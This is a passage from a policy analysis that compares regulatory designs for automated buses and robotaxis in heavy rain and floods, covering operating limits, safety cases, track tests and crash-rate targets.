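Under this option, each manufacturer would have to state the heaviest rain and deepest water its vehicle can handle, and the vehicle would have to stop or leave service beyond either limit. Eiheiji's carts and Zoox's robotaxis already run under weather limits, though neither limit is a number. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, including buses, has a more detailed version of this rule.

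The EU regulation requires the vehicle to recognise the conditions that define its limits, including rain, snow, fog, light and road markings, and to anticipate leaving those limits. When it reaches one, it must warn any operator and make a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which means stopping in the safest possible place, normally decelerating at no more than 4 metres per second squared (0.41 g). The regulation's list does not include standing water, although a manufacturer could add it.

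The strongest argument for this design is that the vehicle only has to stay within the conditions for which evidence exists, so nobody needs to know how it performs in every kind of storm. Limits can also change quickly, as Waymo's did on the day of the San Antonio accident.

The main weakness is that the manufacturer chooses the limits, as the EU regulation provides. A company could declare 100 mm/h on little evidence, or declare 2 mm/h and leave passengers without a service on most wet days. A common vocabulary would at least make the declarations comparable. The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) sets out how to describe operating limits, with weather, visibility and road surface condition as key elements. BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020) is a similar British specification. Such documents help a manufacturer describe its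 limits but don't specify how much rain is too much.

### Who measures the rain, and how fast

A rainfall limit only works if someone measures the rain where the vehicle is. Official alerts cover wide areas and came too late in Atlanta. City rain gauges are more precise, but a storm can drench one street while a gauge a few kilometres away stays nearly dry. A gauge on the vehicle would measure the rain in the right place but would still need time for each reading. Each disdrometer sample in the Chinese study took a minute, during which a bus at 25 mph travels about 670 m. If the rain rose from 10 to 50 mm/h in that time, the bus in the earlier example could drive several blocks with too little lidar range to stop for a person.

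Measuring the detection range directly would be faster. A bus on a fixed route passes the same lamp posts on every trip, and its map records where they are. If it normally detects a post at 50 m and now detects it at 30 m, its range has fallen by 40%, whether from rain, spray or dirt on the lens. With posts 30 m apart, the bus would get a new reading every 2.7 s at 25 mph. A post is easier to detect than a person, so the manufacturer would have to establish how the two ranges compare. The rule could then require the bus to drive slowly enough that its stopping distance stays shorter than its detection range for pedestrians.

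The vehicle also needs a safe way to withdraw if water rises where it has stopped. Under the EU regulation, it may not resume normal driving until its own checks or an operator confirms that the cause of the stop has gone, which could take hours in a storm. But an operator on board or in a control room may request that it move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. At that speed it could cover 200 m in two minutes, while the water in the earlier example of an underpass filling at 1.1 m an hour would rise about 4 cm. This should usually be fast enough if an operator responds promptly, but responses may be slower during a citywide flood, when many other vehicles may be waiting.

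UN drafters have faced a related question about what an automated vehicle may do once it is outside its limits. They reached a compromise on the guidance after several rounds of discussion, according to *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

### A reviewed safety case

Under this design the manufacturer would write a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicle is safe enough within its operating limits, and a reviewer would have to accept the argument before the vehicle entered service. The UN's global technical regulation, which the United States voted for in June 2026, is based on this idea. The regulation can work with either self-certification or government approval, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle-security company. UN Regulation No. 185, which the UN approved at the same meeting, is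 for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals.

Both rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told UN delegates in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also show that their simulations and other test methods are credible.

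The UN leaves the rainfall rate to the manufacturer. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global regulation does not prescribe a single performance figure. According to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells scenario-testing software, the manufacturer must explain how it chose test scenarios to cover the foreseeable conditions within the vehicle's operating limits. Approval for heavy rain would therefore require evidence of how the bus performs in it. If the manufacturer excluded heavy rain, it would have to show that the bus could recognise those conditions and stop operating in them.

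Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The "roughly one month" that UN News gave in June does not fit that timetable. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that governments were still working out how to apply the rules when a workshop on them first met on 15 October. It also reports that other UN expert groups concluded that urban shuttles might eventually need their own vehicle category.

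The EU regulation, in force since 2022, is more specific about weather. It covers passenger services in a defined area or on a fixed route, which suits a city shuttle. It names heavy rain as an example of a critical condition. The vehicle must handle every reasonably foreseeable critical situation within its limits, adapt its speed to rain, and switch on its wipers when needed.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. It removed limits on how many vehicles a manufacturer could have approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), which describes the effect mainly for automated parking.

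The 2022 text requires the manufacturer to show that its system does not increase risk compared with a human-driven vehicle, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. If the manufacturer treated heavy rain as a separate scenario, a good record in dry weather could not offset a poor one in storms, as it could in an average crash rate.

The regulation combines the safety case with some fixed requirements. At up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian crossing in plain view at 5 km/h, or a cyclist at 15 km/h. For someone who steps out from behind an obstacle, it need only cut the impact speed by 20 km/h. When a vehicle cuts in or a pedestrian starts to cross, it must avoid a collision if the time left before impact exceeds

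T = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed, β the assumed deceleration, ρ the 0.1 s the system needs to start braking, and τ the time the deceleration takes to build up. For a vehicle with standing passengers, the regulation sets β at 2.4 metres per second squared (0.24 g) when another vehicle cuts in, but at 6 (0.61 g) for a pedestrian or cyclist. It therefore accepts a greater risk of falls on board to protect someone outside.

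These figures are hard to meet in the rain. At 40 km/h, the formula requires a bus with standing passengers to avoid a pedestrian who appears about 1.1 s ahead. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the bus would need about 1.6 s. Slowing down would not solve this, because the formula also allows less time at lower speeds, and at every speed it assumes more grip than the road has. The requirement applies "independently of environmental conditions", so the manufacturer would have to exclude slippery roads from its operating limits or justify different figures, which the regulation allows. An air-braked bus may need different figures even in the dry, because the regulation assumes that braking builds up in 0.12 s on a vehicle with standing passengers, while NHTSA's air-brake calculation allows 0.45 s.

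ISO 34502, published in 2022, is a framework for choosing test scenarios and using them to judge an automated system's safety. A reviewer can use it with ISO 34503, which covers how to describe operating limits, to check whether the safety case for a bus that runs in heavy rain includes tests on wet roads and in poor visibility. The reviewer still has to judge whether those tests are enough to show that the bus is safe.

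The best reason to require a safety case is that it can cover hazards for which nobody has written a test, such as an underpass that floods on one route. But reviewers may disagree, and they can check only part of the evidence. EU authorities use spot checks, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and selected tests. Simulation may not replace the physical tests that the regulation requires. A US version would also have to add a review to self-certification.

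### A crash rate in service

A rule could instead require a fleet to show that it hits pedestrians and cyclists no more often than human bus drivers do. The EU regulation has a similar indicative target for deaths, one per 10 million hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet meets that target would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 68 years for 100 buses running 12 hours a day.

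Insurance data can be used to set a target for less severe harm. According to the Federal Transit Administration's final report on the Pierce Transit trial, 25 Washington State agencies had 46 claims involving cyclists and 98 involving pedestrians between 2009 and 2020. Their buses drove about 683 million miles on fixed routes over the same period, an average of one such claim every 4.7 million miles. These 144 claims made up under 2% of all claims but about 14% of the total net cost.

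If claims happen at random at a rate λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). For 95% confidence that a new fleet is no worse than the Washington buses, that chance must be at most 5% at the Washington rate, so the fleet must drive at least 3/λ miles, or about 14 million, without a claim. To show the same for heavy rain, it must drive that far in heavy rain. If 1% of its miles are in such rain, that takes about 1.4 billion miles in total.

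| Claims during the trial | Miles needed in the relevant conditions | Total miles if 1% are in heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 million | 1.4 billion |
| 1 | 22 million | 2.2 billion |
| 2 | 30 million | 3.0 billion |

Pierce Transit's 30 equipped buses would take about 11 years to drive 14 million miles. All 25 Washington agencies together would take about 25 years to drive 1.4 billion miles. Agencies across the United States that serve fewer than a million people could cover that distance in under three years, but only if all their buses ran the same system throughout.

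A system exactly twice as safe as the Washington drivers would have only a 22% chance of meeting a requirement of no claims in 14 million miles. Allowing some claims would make the test fairer but would require more miles.

Jacksonville's shuttles have driven 61,000 automated miles with no incident attributed to the automated system, but that record is too short to prove much. At 95% confidence, the authority can show only that the rate of such incidents is no higher than about one per 20,000 miles. That limit is more than 200 times the Washington rate. An ordinary Washington bus would have had a 99% chance of covering the same distance without a pedestrian or cyclist claim.

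The Washington figures are also an imperfect target. They count insurance claims, which may miss minor contacts, and they come from agencies outside the largest cities. They don't separate rain from dry weather, so a proper comparison would need a human crash rate for heavy rain. That rate is probably higher than the average, so fewer miles would be needed.

A crash rate measures the harm the rule is meant to prevent, including harm nobody foresaw. Its main weakness is that the public would have to ride in and walk in front of vehicles using the system for years before anyone knew whether it met the threshold.

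Counting events that are more frequent than injuries, such as entries into dangerous water, would give results sooner. To show with 95% confidence that vehicles enter dangerous water less than once per 1,000 hours of driving in heavy rain, a fleet needs about 3,000 of those hours without an entry. A hundred vehicles could reach that total by driving 30 hours each in heavy rain. It is harder to establish how well a low rate of such events predicts a low rate of injuries.

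### Which design would have stopped the San Antonio car

The Waymo car in San Antonio detected possibly impassable water on a 40 mph road but only slowed down. The designs would have dealt with this failure very differently:

| Design | Would it have caught the failure? |
|---|---|
| Track test with a pedestrian in rain | No, because it tests detection and braking for people |
| Track test with a flooded lane | Yes, if run at about 40 mph, since the defect affected higher speed roads |
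| Operating limit on rainfall | Only if the limit had already taken the car off the road |
| Operating limit on standing water, with a required stop | Yes, because the car had detected the water |
| Reviewed safety case | Possibly, if the reviewer asked about floods on fast roads |
| Crash rate in service | No, because the car was empty and the fleet's overall record was good |

The limit on standing water is the most direct remedy because it would take the decision away from the software that made the mistake, and the car would have had to stop for any lane it judged possibly impassable. It would have helped less with the Atlanta car that entered a flooded road at normal speed, and it would leave more cars stopped in traffic.

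Waymo's cars got stuck in flooding in Phoenix in September 2025, so a reviewer of the company's safety case in early 2026 would have had good reason to ask about floods. A rule requiring companies to report every vehicle stopped by water would also have produced a warning in early April, when another Waymo car was stranded in San Antonio.

### Where developers, regulators and advocates stand

Developers mostly favour safety cases. OICA, the international association of carmakers, welcomed the UN drafts as a basis for certifying automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In the United States, developers have largely supported the House bill that would require safety cases for automated commercial vehicles. A safety case lets a company choose its own methods and thresholds, so new technology is easier to deploy but the public has a harder time comparing vehicles.

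Regulators are less united. The US delegate to the UN talks called the global regulation useful for industry and consumers, but NHTSA's administrator wants manufacturers to know for certain whether a vehicle complies, which suggests a preference for tests. China's delegate described a national regulation based on the UN draft but with more detailed provisions. This may mean some governments consider a safety case insufficient on its own.

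Safety researchers often ask how to make tests more realistic. The equivalent-rainfall paper accepts track testing but calls for facilities to prove that their rain resembles natural rain. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who commented on Waymo's floods, stressed the need for data from real storms, which a track cannot provide.

Safety advocates tend to want binding requirements, such as the sensor tests in rain that Consumer Reports has asked for, but they do not all agree about driverless vehicles. Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported Zoox's exemption, which relies on a weather ban instead of a rain test. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as motor sport, is cautious about the UN rules. Its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, called them the beginning of a regulatory framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology, according to FIA's *First UN Global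 Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.

### Combining the designs

The designs work better together, because each can supply evidence that another lacks. A track test can keep a manufacturer from declaring a limit it cannot justify. Suppose a bus passes the test at 25 mph in rain equivalent to 20 mm/h, the heaviest for which the equivalent-rainfall method has natural samples. The manufacturer could then declare a limit of at most 20 mm/h at that speed. Before the bus could run in heavier rain, the manufacturer would have to test it in that rain at a lower speed or with harder braking.

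On the road, the bus would monitor its detection range and slow down whenever that range fell below its stopping distance. It would treat water of unknown depth as outside its limits, stop before entering it and have a planned way to turn round or withdraw. Track tests could check both behaviours using a partly blocked sensor and a flooded dip.

The safety case would cover situations that track tests could not, such as crowds at a particular stop, a storm that stops 20 buses at once, or passengers who need help leaving a stranded vehicle. The transit agency would have to contribute because it knows the route. It could not easily review its own work, so a state regulator or the federal bus testing centre at Pennsylvania State University might review it instead. Either would need new expertise and money.

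Once the buses were in service, the agency would report every pedestrian contact, passenger fall, unplanned stop in rain and entry into standing water, along with the hours driven in heavy rain. It could tighten the limit after a single entry into deep water, without waiting for enough crashes to prove a trend. Loosening the limit would require more evidence. Some of it would come from supervised runs in storms, so that a cautious limit did not keep the buses off the road in wet weather indefinitely.

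NHTSA could put the rain test and the flooded-lane test into an FMVSS, because both can give a clear pass or fail. Limits that change with experience suit the conditions NHTSA attaches to exemptions. A city could require reporting and outside review in its purchase contract. Buses with ordinary controls need no exemption, so the contract may be the only place to require anything beyond the tests for them.
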